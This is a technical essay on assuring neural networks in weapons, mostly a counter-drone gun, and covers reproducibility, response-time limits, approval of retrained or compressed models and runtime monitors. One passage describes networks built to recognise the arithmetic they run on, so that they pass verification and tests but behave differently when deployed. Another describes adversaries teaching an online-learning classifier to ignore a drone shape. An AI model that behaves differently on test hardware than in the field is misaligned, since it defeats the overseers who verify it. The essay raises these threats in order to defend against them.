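A perfectly repeatable network can still change its answer when the image changes slightly. The Department of Defense guidebook lists this sensitivity as a separate test problem. In service it matters more than rounding, because a camera never records exactly the same image twice. The smallest change an 8-bit camera can record in a pixel is about 0.4% of the pixel's full range, which is tens of thousands of times larger than a single rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

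The replay test can partly cover this if the team adds realistic sensor noise to the recordings, or shifts the image by one pixel, and counts how many decisions change. That count needs its own limit, because a network could pass every replay of the original recordings and still change its decisions when the image changes slightly.

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a network has some property, for example that no change of up to 0.1 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can alter the label of a given image. These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that such a proof can fail for the network that actually runs, because computers round their calculations.

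They first dimmed a test image until the verifier could only just prove that its label was safe. They then searched the permitted changes for the altered image that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they added tiny random disturbances until rounding errors made the network choose a different label, which the verifier had proved no permitted change could do.

They tried this on two small networks with five ways of doing the arithmetic, using 32 images for each combination:

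| Routine | Handwritten digits: successes out of 32 | Small photographs: successes out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| Default routine, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, GPU | 7 | 25 |

The searches succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd routine, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of those successes. Each routine makes different rounding errors, so each needed its own search, and a proof that holds in practice for one routine may fail for another.

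These cases were constructed at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so they do not show that ordinary images often break a proof. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) removed one of the artificial steps by finding failures around unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard also reject the obvious fix of proving safety for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. This gives no guarantee, because the gap between the claimed and the true limit can be much larger for some networks. A sound proof must account for every rounding error in the routine that will run on the weapon, unless the network uses coarse whole-number arithmetic that removes those errors.

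An attacker who can influence the network itself can make it behave differently on different computers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and use it to mislead a verifier. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. In a weapons programme, a saboteur at a supplier could use the same method to make a network perform well on the test computer and badly on the munition. A replay test on the munition's own processor makes this harder to hide. Other attacks need access only to the input. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes images that get one label with Intel's mathematical software and another with Nvidia's.

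### How strict the requirement should be

The best argument for requiring bit-identical outputs is accident investigation. If the depot's gun shoots down the hospital's helicopter, investigators will replay the sensor data. If the replay gives 0.9899 when the gun must have had at least 0.99 to fire, they can't tell whether the cause is a rounding difference, missing data or a fault in the gun. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's article about running neural networks on different devices, makes the same case for cars. It warns that exact replay takes significant engineering effort, because someone has to track every driver version.

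Bit-identical outputs also make regression tests much more sensitive. These tests check that a software update has not changed anything by accident. If the update should not affect the classifier, a single changed bit in the output shows that it did. If the test allows a tolerance, a small bug can pass as rounding. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of loosening the tolerance whenever a test fails, and argues that engineers can find and remove the causes of numerical differences between runs.

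Some military engineers expect strict determinism, although MIL-STD-882E does not list repeatable output as a requirement. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, including engineers from the US Army's armaments centre, describes the level of rigor in the standard as ensuring that the end product is "fully deterministic". This is their interpretation, but a programme may meet assessors who share it.

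The case for requiring consistent decisions rather than bit-identical outputs is that rounding differences rarely change a classifier's decision, while sensor noise constantly changes its input. Strict repeatability also ties a programme to particular hardware, which is a serious handicap when a war uses up thousands of drones a month and makers fit whatever processors they can buy. Money spent on making outputs bit-identical might prevent more wrongful engagements if it went to more test tracks in fog.

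For a fixed image classifier on dedicated hardware, bit-identical outputs are easy enough to achieve that the programme can require them within each approved type of unit. This takes a fixed routine, a fixed batch size and no random sampling. Between types, the programme can use the tolerance and the decision rule. For a large language model on shared servers, the slowdown from requiring bit-identical outputs is harder to justify in everyday use. It may be enough to store each output with the exact input and settings, and to keep a slower repeatable mode for tests and investigations.

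Logs can reduce the need for exact replay. If the depot's gun saves the logits it computed, investigators know what it acted on, even if their own computer gets slightly different numbers. A munition that explodes on impact destroys its log, so the data survives only if the munition transmitted it first, which jamming may prevent. For those weapons, the programme should keep at least one identical unit of every version it fields, because a replay on that unit may be the only way to find out what score the munition computed.

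## Specifying and testing response time

The replay tests compare what the system computes, but not how long it takes. The depot's classifier scores each track about ten times a second. Keeping the gun pointed at a moving target requires a tracker that processes every camera frame, and a correct result from that tracker is a failure if it comes late.

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. A target flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, moves about 10 metres in that time. If the software treats a position that is one frame old as current, the gun aims about 10 metres behind the target.

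Losing the frame does much less harm, as long as the system knows it is missing, because the system can then assume that the target kept its last speed and direction. Even if the target turns at five times the force of gravity, this prediction is only about 25 centimetres off after a tenth of a second, but 6 metres off after half a second. Every result therefore needs to include the time the camera took the image, so that the system can recognise late results.

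Rare overruns matter because a tracker processes 18,000 frames in ten minutes. If it overruns once in 10,000 frames, it will overrun about twice in that time.

### Average, slowest observed and worst case

A component's average time shows how fast it usually is. Its worst-case execution time, which developers examine under DO-178C, may be longer than the slowest time testers record because it covers every possible input and hardware state. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* distinguishes this from the worst-case response time, which engineers calculate for the whole schedule of tasks. The limit should apply to response time because it includes any wait for the processor.

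Measurements on NVIDIA hardware show how much longer slow runs can take than typical ones. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, timed a small image classifier on the Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, ran several classifiers on a workstation graphics card while other programs kept the computer busy. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten runs of a network whose code has no branches.

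| Source | Network and hardware | Conditions | Typical time (ms) | Slow runs (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swami and Chougule | MobileNetV2, Jetson GPU | Quiet | 1.23 | Slowest of 500: 3.92 |
| Swami and Chougule | MobileNetV2, Jetson GPU | Another program using memory | 1.47 | Slowest of 2,000: 6.79 |
| Swami and Chougule | MobileNetV2, Jetson CPU | Quiet | 171 | Slowest of 500: 250 |
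| Sinha and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, RTX A6000 | Busy; a reserved CPU core starts each run | 0.83 | Fastest to slowest of 50,000: 98 |
| *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* | Unbranched code, NVIDIA GPU | Ten runs | 24.3 | Slowest of 10: 54.0 |

A 98-millisecond stall lasts almost three frames, during which the target moves 29 metres. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) found steadier timing in small detectors on an older Jetson, with jitter (variation in timing) well below 1 millisecond even with injected faults. But it describes slow runs by the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the 99th percentile leaves out the slowest 1% of frames, which amounts to 180 frames in ten minutes.

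The network also takes up only part of the time budget. Zhang, Machida and Carnevali (2026), in *Input Resolution Matters*, timed the detector YOLOv11n on a Jetson Orin NX. With images 960 pixels wide, preparing the image took 6.7 milliseconds on average, running the network 20.4 and processing the boxes 2.9, for a total of 30 of the 33 milliseconds available. If the three times vary independently and follow normal curves, about 4% of frames would overrun. With images already at the network's own width of 640 pixels, the total was 26 milliseconds, and the same calculation gives about one overrun in 30,000 frames. The second estimate is much less reliable, because real delays often have a longer tail than a normal curve. A camera that delivers images at the right size saves 4 milliseconds without any change to the network.

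Some of the delay occurs outside the software. In a camera-to-screen test by Sinha and colleagues, the usual arrangement took 16.2 milliseconds from light to screen, of which processing took less than 1 millisecond. A limit on software time alone would have covered very little of the delay.

### Why the same arithmetic can take longer

A plain feed-forward network passes data through its layers once and does the same arithmetic on all images of one size, so there is only one path through its code to time. In ordinary software with many branches, an analyst has to find the slowest of a huge number of paths. The run times of programs that contain networks can still vary a lot. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) found that the gap between the fastest and slowest runs was 33% of the average for the detector YOLOv3, 122% for a standard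 route planner, and 344% for a lane finder built on a network.

Hardware causes much of the variation. In the unbranched program, the first layer's running time varied by about 1%, while the whole network took from 16 to 54 milliseconds. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* calls NVIDIA's graphics processors black boxes whose worst-case running time nobody can guarantee.

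Researchers have worked out part of how NVIDIA's GPUs schedule work. According to *Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024), the driver on NVIDIA's embedded boards gives each program a slice of time in turn and ignores the priorities set in the operating system. NVIDIA's profiling tool doesn't report switches between programs, so an engineer sees only that a routine took longer. In *GCAPS* (2024), researchers gave what they believe is the first formal worst-case analysis of this scheduling, along with a replacement that follows the priorities.

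Reserving a processor core for the classifier does not eliminate variation in its response time. Sinha and colleagues had done this when they measured the 98-millisecond spread, but each run still went through driver software and memory that other programs could disturb. They then kept the whole loop on the graphics processor, so that the CPU no longer had to start each run. The spread fell to between 0.009 and 0.086 milliseconds across five networks, though these measurements do not establish a worst-case bound.

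Running several networks side by side adds queues. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave three networks a graphics card each and combined their results. A notable share of the frames were 10 to 15 frames behind the latest one when processing began. At 30 frames a second, that is a delay of up to half a second, in which a target moving at 300 metres a second travels 150 metres.

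Slowdowns caused by heat take longer to appear. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a vision-language model began to slow its clock after 14 to 17 minutes and eventually lost about 24% of its speed. With that slowdown, a tracker that normally took 30 milliseconds would take 39 and exceed the limit on every frame, but it would pass a ten-minute test because the test would end before the slowdown began. *ThermE* (2026) found that the CPU and graphics processor on one Jetson board heat each other, so a busy program on one can slow the other.

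Response time also depends on the number of objects in view. Many detectors produce overlapping boxes and then filter them, which takes longer in a crowded scene. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this step. *TrackFlood* (2026) points out that an attacker can still overload the tracker behind such a detector, because the tracker's work grows with the number of detections. An enemy could try to do this with cheap decoys. The depot can cap the work at 32 objects, but then somebody has to decide which objects the system drops.

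Text generation is the hardest case because a language model stops when it happens to produce an end marker. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found that output lengths have a heavy tail, so very long answers are not especially rare. Long answers also take more time per token. In *SnowballCost* (2026), a million tokens took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as a linear forecast predicted. Capping the length limits response time but may cut the answer off before its conclusion.

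*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) sets its deadlines from the slowest of 300 runs, which took 186 milliseconds for its smallest language model and 613 for its largest. Under the same conditions, the next run has about a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300. The system therefore needs the routine its designers included for handling overruns.

### Analysis, extrapolation and design

Static analysis calculates an upper bound on a program's running time from its code and a model of the processor, without running the program. ACETONE, a code generator from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, makes this possible for some trained neural networks by turning them into simple C code. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends it to processors with several cores. For a network based on GoogLeNet, an image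 classifier from 2014, the analysis gave a bound of 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The bound fell by only 8% because two large early layers were not split between the cores.

On a real four-core chip, the network took 2.2 billion cycles, about a tenth of the bound. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the analysis tool did not support this chip and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues had to analyse a different one. They also covered interference between cores with a margin instead of analysing it. In one of ten runs, one layer took about twice as long as usual.

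At a billion cycles per second, 2.2 billion cycles take 2.2 seconds. A tracker that must respond within 33 milliseconds would need a network well over 60 times smaller, or a faster processor. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that aviation is "not yet ready" for accelerators, which would otherwise be the obvious solution. For now, static bounds suit small networks, such as one inside a runtime monitor.

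Measurement works on any hardware, and *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) calls it the most common technique in industry. Engineers can estimate times longer than any they have observed by fitting a curve to the slowest runs and extending it, a method called extreme-value analysis. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applied this method to 10,000 frames for each setting of a radar system to estimate the time that one frame in a million would exceed. The estimates were only 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above a simpler limit, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%. The paper describes its bound as empirical, not proven.

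That caution is justified. If a long stall happens once in 50,000 frames, a sample of 10,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, and a curve fitted to that sample would not show the risk.

If the permitted overrun rate isn't too low, testers can check it by counting overruns. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one frame in 10,000 overruns, they need about 30,000 frames without an overrun, or 17 minutes of video. For one in a million, they need 28 hours. This takes far less work than a calibration test because nobody has to label the targets. But overruns tend to come in clusters, so testers should spread the frames over many restarts, temperatures and loads.

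They should also time the system from outside. Swami and Chougule recorded an electrical signal at the start and end of each run. In three sessions with heavy writing to storage, the software log listed all 100 runs as complete, but the external recording was missing some or all of the signals. The cause may have been the board or the recording equipment, but the software log alone did not show a problem.

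Designers can also choose hardware that is easier to analyse. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a neural network chip in which each core has its own local memory and follows a schedule fixed in advance, so engineers can calculate a timing bound for the whole chip from the bounds for its parts. A simpler option is to run an ordinary chip below its top speed. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) reports 1,823 episodes of heat throttling in 30 minutes on a Raspberry Pi at full speed. Lowering the clock limit by 25% reduced the frame rate by about 15% and left the outputs identical bit for bit.

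### The aviation guidance on multicore processors

Aviation has already dealt with a similar problem, in which programs running on different cores of one chip compete for memory and delay each other. EASA's *Use of multi-core processors* (2022) calls each route for such delays an interference channel, and asks developers of more critical software to find these channels and check their countermeasures against them. Both this document and the US version, FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), are advisory.

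Under the European text, developers may time a program by itself if the platform stops other programs from taking its processor time and resources, or if they have dealt with the interference in another way. Otherwise, they must determine the worst-case time by analysis and confirm it on the real processor with all the software running. Under this rule, a tracker that takes 25 milliseconds alone but 36 alongside the radio and navigation software would fail a 33-millisecond limit.

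The guidance exempts graphics processors that work only under another core's control. The exemption is meant for cores that don't share memory, so it may not cover boards on which the CPU and graphics processor share memory. Either way, the guidance offers little specific help with graphics processors, on which most neural networks run.

The closest military text is the US Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* (2022). Its draft standards call for a worst-case execution time for each process and watchdogs that detect failures. They forbid clock-speed changes and power-saving modes during operation, and they limit the load on each core to 90% in the worst conditions. A chip that slows down when hot would break the clock-speed rule, so it needs enough cooling to prevent this.

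### A requirement that covers overruns

For the depot's tracker, the text might read:

| Element | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Time limit | Each result shall reach the gun controller within 50 milliseconds of the moment the camera captures the frame. The software may use at most 30 of these. |
| Permitted overruns | Fewer than one frame in 100,000 shall overrun, with one-sided 95% confidence. |
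| Conditions | The limits apply with all software running and 32 objects in view, after an hour at the highest permitted temperature. If more objects appear, the tracker shall keep the 32 nearest and warn the operator. |
| Settings | The clock speed shall stay fixed, with power saving off. |
| Test | An external instrument shall time at least 300,000 frames, spread over at least 20 restarts. A missing signal counts as an overrun. |
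| Action on an overrun | A separate watchdog shall discard the late result. The tracker may predict the target's position for up to two missing frames in a row, but the gun shall not open fire on a prediction. After three missing frames in a row, or five in a minute, the gun shall stop firing and the system shall switch to its fallback. |

The software limit of 30 milliseconds applies the Air Force's 90% rule to the time available for each frame. The test requires just under three hours of video if no frame overruns. At the permitted rate, an overrun should happen about once an hour, so five in a minute would mean something has changed, such as the temperature. A single 98-millisecond stall could use up all three missing frames and stop the gun during a raid, so the developer has to find and remove the cause of such stalls before the system enters service.

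## Approving a retrained, compressed or ported model

Every test described so far applies to one set of weights running on one type of computer. The depot will eventually get a new version of its classifier. The developer may retrain the model on images of a new drone, compress it to fit a cheaper board, or port it to another chip because the old one is no longer made. After any of these changes, the gun can fire at different objects even if the classifier's average accuracy stays the same.

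### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Whenever two models give the same image different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Two models that are each 95% accurate can therefore disagree on at most 10% of images, which happens when their mistakes never overlap. If there are only two labels and the mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Models trained on the same data usually disagree less than that, because some images are hard for both.

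Even a small disagreement between models can matter. The depot's old and new classifiers could each trigger the gun on 1,500 test tracks, make eight errors and pass. The old model's errors might all be gulls, while the new model's are seven gulls and the hospital's helicopter. Their error rates would be the same, but nobody responsible for the gun would treat the two models as equivalent.

Retraining produces such differences even when nobody changes the data, because training starts from random weights. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) describes an experiment that D'Amour and other Google researchers reported in 2020. They trained 50 versions of an image classifier by the same process. All 50 did well on the ordinary test, but their results varied widely on stress tests with altered images, and some that coped well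 with pixelated images did badly on high-contrast ones. This problem is called underspecification, which means that many models satisfy the training data and the test equally well, and neither the data nor the test shows which will work in the field.

Many current networks start from the same large pretrained model, so their training runs may differ less than those 50 did. A programme can measure this by training ten versions from different random seeds and comparing their error rates in each condition. If the rates run from 0.4% to 0.6% on clear days but from 1% to 7% in fog, a version that passes in fog is acceptable, but its pass is poor evidence that the next retrained version will pass too. Novak mentions an expensive remedy, which is to train many models and keep the one that does best under stress. The chosen model then needs to be confirmed on fresh data, like any model chosen from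 several candidates.

### What compression does to the scores

The usual way to compress a network is to replace its 32-bit weights with 8-bit integers, each multiplied by a common step. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005, and a weight of 0.0132 rounds to 3 × 0.005 = 0.015. Thousands of these rounding errors partly cancel, and the remainder shifts the logits.

A shift in the logits can ruin calibration without changing any label, and so without changing accuracy. With two classes, the label depends only on which logit is larger, while the gun's decision depends on how far the "hostile drone" logit leads the other. If compression reduces every lead by a tenth, a track with a lead of 5.0 drops from a score of 0.993 to 0.989, and the gun no longer fires at it. If compression increases every lead by a tenth, a track with a lead of 4.2 rises from 0.985 to just above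 0.990, and the gun fires at a track it would have held fire on before.

Temperature scaling can undo a uniform change of this kind, but only if the developer fits the temperature to the compressed model instead of reusing the original model's. The shift may also be larger for blurred or unusual objects than for clear ones, in which case no single temperature can remove it.

An 8-bit format also has a highest value, and the software reduces anything larger to that value. Developers often set this limit by running sample images through the network. If the limit caps the lead at 5.0, no track can score above 0.9933. The depot's gun could still fire at its threshold of 0.99, but a gun with a threshold of 0.999 would never fire.

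Porting a model to another chip should be the mildest of the three changes. If the weights and precision stay the same, only the rounding differs, and a replay test can check that. But the software for the new chip may also merge layers, replace an operation it doesn't support or resize images by another method, and each of these can move scores much further than rounding does. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the US Army already requires a separate assessment before an AI product approved for its office network can run on devices in the field. These approvals certify software for use on a network, so they don't replace retesting the scores.

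### A procedure for approving a new version

US acquisition rules give programmes little help with these decisions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. It finds weak or missing guidance on tracing models, what should trigger retraining, and how to handle gradual loss of performance.

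Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, fill part of this gap. Several of them work at the Pentagon's AI office. They treat retraining as a common type of modification, which calls for a formal request, a review and a check that every unit runs the right configuration. They also want systems reassessed at regular intervals and after major changes. They deliberately set no pass marks, so the programme has to supply its own. For the depot, the steps could be:

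1. Freeze the training data, code, weights, calibration settings, compiler and driver versions and hardware settings, and record a hash of each file. Before the gun is switched on, staff compare the hashes of the installed files with those of the tested ones.
2. Replay a fixed set of safety cases that the system must get right. These include the hospital's helicopter from many angles, the depot's own quadcopters, known decoys and objects like those that earlier versions wrongly engaged. A single failure stops the approval.
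3. Run the old and new versions on the same large set of recordings, and list every track on which one would fire and the other would not.
4. Have an analyst examine each new error and look for a common cause, such as a camera angle or a type of wing.
5. Measure calibration again and repeat the acceptance test on recordings that neither the developer nor any earlier approval has used.
6. Record which earlier evidence still counts, why, and who decided.

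The second step is stricter than the third because a programme can insist on no new failures among a few hundred safety cases, but needs a statistical limit for everything else. NASA's *SWE-191* requires project managers to show by regression testing that no defects have entered software that had already passed its tests. A retrained network can rarely meet that rule literally, because it nearly always gets something wrong that its predecessor got right.

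Comparing both versions on the same tracks makes that limit much more sensitive. Suppose that on 5,000 harmless tracks the old version would have fired 20 times and the new one 28 times, with 16 of these errors shared. The new version has then removed 4 errors and added 12. If it were no worse than the old one, 12 or more of the 16 changes would be for the worse only about 4% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse, and the analyst can study the recordings of the 12 added errors. If the versions had been tested on different tracks, a difference of eight could easily be chance.

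The safety cases are no longer a valid test if the developer trains on them. When the gun wrongly engages an object, the developer needs that recording to correct the model, so the test team should make new recordings of similar objects and keep them secret. The team should also replace some of the safety cases regularly, because each failed approval gives the developer a hint about what they contain.

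How much earlier evidence survives depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence that can still count | What the team must repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chip, same weights and precision, replay within tolerance | Calibration and error tests | Response time, including when hot |
| Compression | Hazard analysis, limits and threshold | Safety cases, calibration, error tests and response time |
| Retraining, same network design and hardware | Hazard analysis, limits, threshold and most timing results | Safety cases, calibration and error tests |
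| New design or supplier | Hazard analysis, if the component's role is the same, and the limits | Everything else |

The depot requires a new test after any change to the model. Under this table, a port counts as the same model only if the replay stays within tolerance. Otherwise, the team should treat it like a compressed model.

### When reproducible training is worth the cost

A frozen model is enough if the programme tests each version it fields and then leaves the weights unchanged. The test covers the exact weights the gun runs, so the next engagement doesn't depend on whether the developer could reproduce them.

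Reproducible training is worth paying for when someone has to draw conclusions from the training process itself. An independent team that retrains from the declared data and gets identical weights has strong evidence that the supplier used that data and nothing else, which matters if sabotage is a concern. Investigators who want to know whether a batch of mislabelled gulls caused a wrongful engagement can retrain without the batch and compare, but the comparison is useless if ordinary retraining changes as many decisions as removing the batch does. A programme that updates often may also want to use one version's results as evidence about the next, which it can do only if it knows how much versions vary.

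The first of these uses needs identical bits, so developers must fix the seeds, the order of the images, the software versions and usually the type of chip. For the other two, they only need to know the spread between runs. Fixing the seed repeats one outcome without reducing that spread, and adding a few images to the training set can change the result as much as a new seed would. Developers should therefore fix the seed to rebuild a model and vary it to test how fragile the training is.

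### The 30-day aim

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), made the strongest official push for fast updates in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. The strategy has Defence Secretary Hegseth directing the department's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be deployed "within 30 days of public release". It also makes this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

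The 30-day aim appears in a passage about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems that AI companies sell. It doesn't fit a classifier trained on secret images of drones, which has no public release from which to count the days. But another passage, on "blockers", isn't limited to frontier models. It lists test and evaluation and certification among the obstacles to fielding, and it sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Military standards and department directives are not statutes, so on a literal reading the board could waive the tests a weapons programme relies on. Hegseth also writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

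The presidential order of June 2026 is less specific. The White House wants the most advanced frontier models available "without delay" and gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures. The order's public text contains no one-month deadline for deployment, although Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it does. It also requires testing and evaluation, and it prohibits unapproved changes by vendors, so they cannot silently update a model every few weeks.

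Progress has been uneven. Courtney reports that authorisation to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's internal AI platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

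Replacements can also be quick when officials have a strong reason. After a dispute over limits on the use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September 2026, as Vincent (2026) describes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. User preference and speed are reasonable criteria, but they don't measure how often the old and new models give different answers about the same intelligence report. The Pentagon may have measured this without telling reporters.

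### The case for speed and the case for retesting

An unchanged model can become dangerous as opponents change their drones and camouflage, making its scores less accurate. Novak expects nearly every fielded system to encounter such shifts and concludes that developers will have to retrain regularly. This pressure is greatest in counter-drone work. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate a "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat changes so quickly (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Revised guidance in November targeted slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

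Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon needed to remove barriers, but argue that cutting evaluation short to meet a 30-day deadline is self-defeating. Operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has determined how it fails, and they work around it.

The depot's figures, which count a wrongful engagement as 99 times as harmful as a missed drone, can be used to test this argument. Suppose a new type of drone appears 50 times a month, and the old classifier catches 40% of them while the new one would catch 80%. Each month of delay lets 20 more drones through, so fielding the new version untested is the better choice only if it adds fewer than one wrongful engagement every five months. Nobody can know whether it meets that limit without testing it. At a remote site where only gulls are at risk and the ratio is 9, the programme could accept two extra wrongful engagements a month, and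 fielding first would be much easier to defend.

Frequent updates, like testing many candidates, make it more likely that some model will pass by luck. If each monthly version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 46%.

Much of the delay comes from collecting test data, which the team can do before a new model exists. The recordings don't depend on the classifier, as long as its scores don't steer the camera, so the team can use a sealed stock of labelled tracks to test any version within days. A team that starts looking for fog only when the new model arrives may wait for months. Each approval uses up 1,500 tracks that reach the threshold, so four updates a year use at least 6,000 tracks. Duplicated testing also slows approval. Courtney points out that one service's certification carries no presumptive weight with another's testers, and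 proposes a tiered certification pathway to speed up approvals.

The depot can also run the new version alongside the old one without connecting the new one to the gun. Staff then need to label only the objects on which the versions disagree, which is far less work than labelling everything. This shows which version is better, but not how often both are wrong, so it can't replace the acceptance test. Meanwhile, operators can use the new version's advice from the first day if they identify each target themselves before the gun fires.

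### Learning during operation

Some systems keep adjusting their weights while in use. Kapusta and colleagues call this "internal drift", because the system moves away from its tested state even if its environment stays the same. A classifier that updates itself daily and takes two weeks to test is always 14 versions ahead of its latest test results. Two guns that have received different sensor data also end up with different models, so investigators can't explain what one did by running a replay on the other.

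The system can also learn from wrong labels. If it treats every object it shot at as a confirmed drone, a gull engaged by mistake becomes a training example of a drone, and the next gull gets a higher drone score. An enemy could do the reverse, flying harmless drones past the depot for weeks until the classifier learns to ignore that shape. Directive 3000.09 calls for a new senior review after a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, but a system that learns in small steps may never make a change large enough to trigger one.

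For a component that can fire a weapon, the programme should forbid changes to the weights in service. It is easier to defend a narrower adaptation, in which the depot could let the software adjust one number within preset limits. That number is the constant the software adds to the "hostile drone" logit to account for the current share of hostile tracks. For the same set of tracks, lowering the constant can only remove engagements, so the highest permitted setting produces at least as many wrongful engagements as any other. The team can therefore run the acceptance test at the highest setting, then check that the gun still engages enough hostile drones at the lowest. Nobody can test millions of freely changing weights this way, because they have no known worst setting.

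## What to do when a model cannot meet the requirements

When a model still fails after every correction and retest, the programme can use it in fewer conditions, add a runtime monitor, limit it to advising an operator, or leave it out. The programme can combine several of these measures in one weapon.

### Using the model in fewer conditions

In the depot's error budget, the classifier exceeded its limit only in rain or fog. Switching off automatic fire in those conditions would preserve 95% of the gun's engagements and lower their error rate from 1.0% to 0.74%, without changing the model's weights.

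Narrowing the conditions a performance claim covers works only if the system can detect whether those conditions hold. A visibility meter can detect fog, but no instrument can establish that the enemy is not using decoys, so a gun whose claim excludes decoys cannot detect when the claim no longer applies. Narrowing also leaves the hard cases to an operator, who has to identify drones in the same fog where the classifier failed.

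The team needs to test the narrower claim on new recordings, because the model's good results in the failed test may have been luck for some of the conditions the team kept.

Flight testers routinely accept narrow conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network joins a crewed aircraft in formation. The test allows flights only in daylight and clear weather, within a fixed band of altitudes and away from other traffic. Narrow tasks also make mistakes easier to spot. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the US Air Force's command and control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can check an AI with a narrow use because they still have a fairly good intuition of what its results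 should look like.

### How a runtime monitor works

Other failures are not tied to any condition the system can measure, so switching the model off in bad weather will not prevent them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet feasible and treats runtime monitors as a practical complement to testing.

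Many monitors follow the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a learned controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in command. On an aircraft, the process might be:

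1. Engineers write each limit as something the aircraft can measure, such as a minimum altitude.
2. They choose a backup manoeuvre that ends in a state the aircraft can safely stay in, such as level flight.
3. Many times a second, the monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if the backup started now.
4. If that whole path stays within the limits, the learned controller remains in command.
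5. If not, the backup takes over until the aircraft meets a set condition for handing back control.

The prediction matters because an aircraft can be within its limits and already too late to stay there. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as a safety margin for the current state x:

margin(x) = min { smallest h along the backup path, h_b at the end of the path }

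Here h is the distance to the nearest limit, and h_b is zero or more if the backup has reached its safe end state. The aircraft is safe as long as the margin is not negative.

Suppose the minimum altitude is 5,700 metres, the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, and the backup can accelerate it upwards at 20 metres per second squared. The aircraft will lose 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres before it levels out, so the backup must start by 5,950 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the aircraft loses another 50 metres, so the trigger must be set at 6,000 metres. A bounded response time is therefore even more important for the monitor than for the network it monitors.

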